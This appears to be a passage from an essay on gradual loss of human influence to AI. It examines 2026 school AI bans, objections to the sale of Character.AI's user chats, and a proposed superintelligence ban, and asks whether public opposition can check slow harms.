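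| AI removes people's leverage | It wins some early limits, then loses force as AI replaces people | Workers whom AI could replace keep winning lasting limits |
| Institutions were already weak | It usually fails even now, unless powerful groups agree with it | The public wins limits that powerful groups oppose |

Successful opposition in 2026 would fit the two views that disagree most. Jedlička expects resistance to have an effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lose force only once institutions no longer need people. To test these views against each other, researchers would have to follow the same kind of dispute for years and see whether workers or citizens win less as AI takes over more of what they do. Events in 2026 are better evidence about whether today's institutions can respond at all.

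### Restrictions on AI in schools

In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

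The possible harm is gradual, since a child who lets AI do the homework learns a little less each week, but adults who know the child well can notice it. A teacher, for example, can ask a student to explain an essay and find that the student cannot. Parents also have more leverage than most people who worry about AI, because voters in Los Angeles elect the school board, and a district can change its classroom rules without a new federal law or an AI company's consent.

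The districts acted before the evidence was clear. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports that a Stanford review found 1,686 papers on AI in education, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A complete ban blocks the more promising use along with the worse one. But waiting for better studies would have given schools time to build lessons around AI, making a later ban harder.

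These decisions are good evidence that an institution can respond to a slow harm while the technology is still new. But schools have little control over what students do at home, and a ban on student use does not stop administrators from handing their own decisions to AI. It is also too early to know whether the districts will keep the rules if other schools do not adopt similar ones.

### The sale of Character.AI's user chats

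Character.AI runs a service in which people talk to AI characters, often as companions. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

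The deaths had focused public attention on particular children and grieving families. The bankruptcy exposed a second concern, because a stranger could now buy private conversations. Since the sale needed a court's approval, the attorneys general had a good opportunity to object at a fixed point before the data changed hands.

In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but the sale still needs court approval. Character.AI announced that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not be transferred. Other users' data will move with the service, which will keep running.

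The exclusion protects the group whose deaths had caused the most alarm. The attorneys general may have helped bring it about, but the timing alone does not prove that they did, and the company had other reasons to avoid a dispute over children's data. The attorneys general objected over who would own the records. They did not address whether adults were coming to rely on AI companions in place of other people, a shift that no sale or court hearing marks and that is closer to the cultural change Kulveit and colleagues fear.

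### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

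This is the closest of the three cases to Jedlička's social singularity, because the sponsors want to stop something before it exists. Forecasts and warnings made the concern visible, since nobody could point to anyone superintelligence had harmed. Sanders used his position to add to the alarm, and in an early December speech he called AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

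A senator can attract attention with a bill, but passing it requires majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature. The bill had not become law by early December, so it placed no new restrictions on developers. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban may be easier to pass, but so far the main effect has been on what politicians discuss.

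Even if the ban passed, it might do little about slow harm, because it targets what an AI system can do, and a gradual loss of human authority depends just as much on what people let the system decide. The invented benefits office could keep handing decisions to its existing system while development of more advanced AI stopped. Reason's title suggests that the bill would also reach some of today's AI. In that case, the effect would depend on whether the office's system had one of the precursor traits.

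### What people notice and what they say they fear

The cases fit the idea that visible harm to identifiable people draws effective opposition more readily than a diffuse loss of influence. New school rules and limits on the sale of data followed worries about children, while the warning about superintelligence had produced no law. But the objectors' leverage also differed. A school district can act alone and a bankruptcy court has to rule on a sale, whereas Congress can leave a bill waiting. Three cases are too few to tell whether visibility or leverage made the difference.

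In a 2025 YouGov survey cited by The Indian Express, over a third of respondents were worried that AI would wipe out humanity. Nobody has seen that harm, so people clearly can worry about something invisible if it is dramatic enough. A slow loss of influence is neither visible nor dramatic, and the survey figure does not show how many people fear it.

Worry does not necessarily stop people from using AI either. The same article reports that more than half of Americans have tried large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Pollsters would learn more by asking people what they would give up. The invented office, for example, could ask claimants whether they would wait three more days for a decision so that caseworkers kept the ability to decide claims without the system. Many might reasonably refuse if they needed the money that week.

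Public anger can also have the wrong target. Jedlička notes that whom people blame for layoffs may matter more than what caused them. Narayanan says that every company he and his colleagues examined that blamed AI for layoffs was under financial pressure and used AI as a convenient excuse. People could therefore mobilise against AI where it had done little, but not object where it had taken over decisions without anyone losing a job.

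The public is therefore better at forcing a response to a known harm than at discovering a slow one. The invented office could help by publishing an annual count of the caseworkers who can still decide claims alone, along with the system's error rate. A local journalist could then report that the count had fallen from 100 to 61 in three years, while the office still had enough people to reverse the change.
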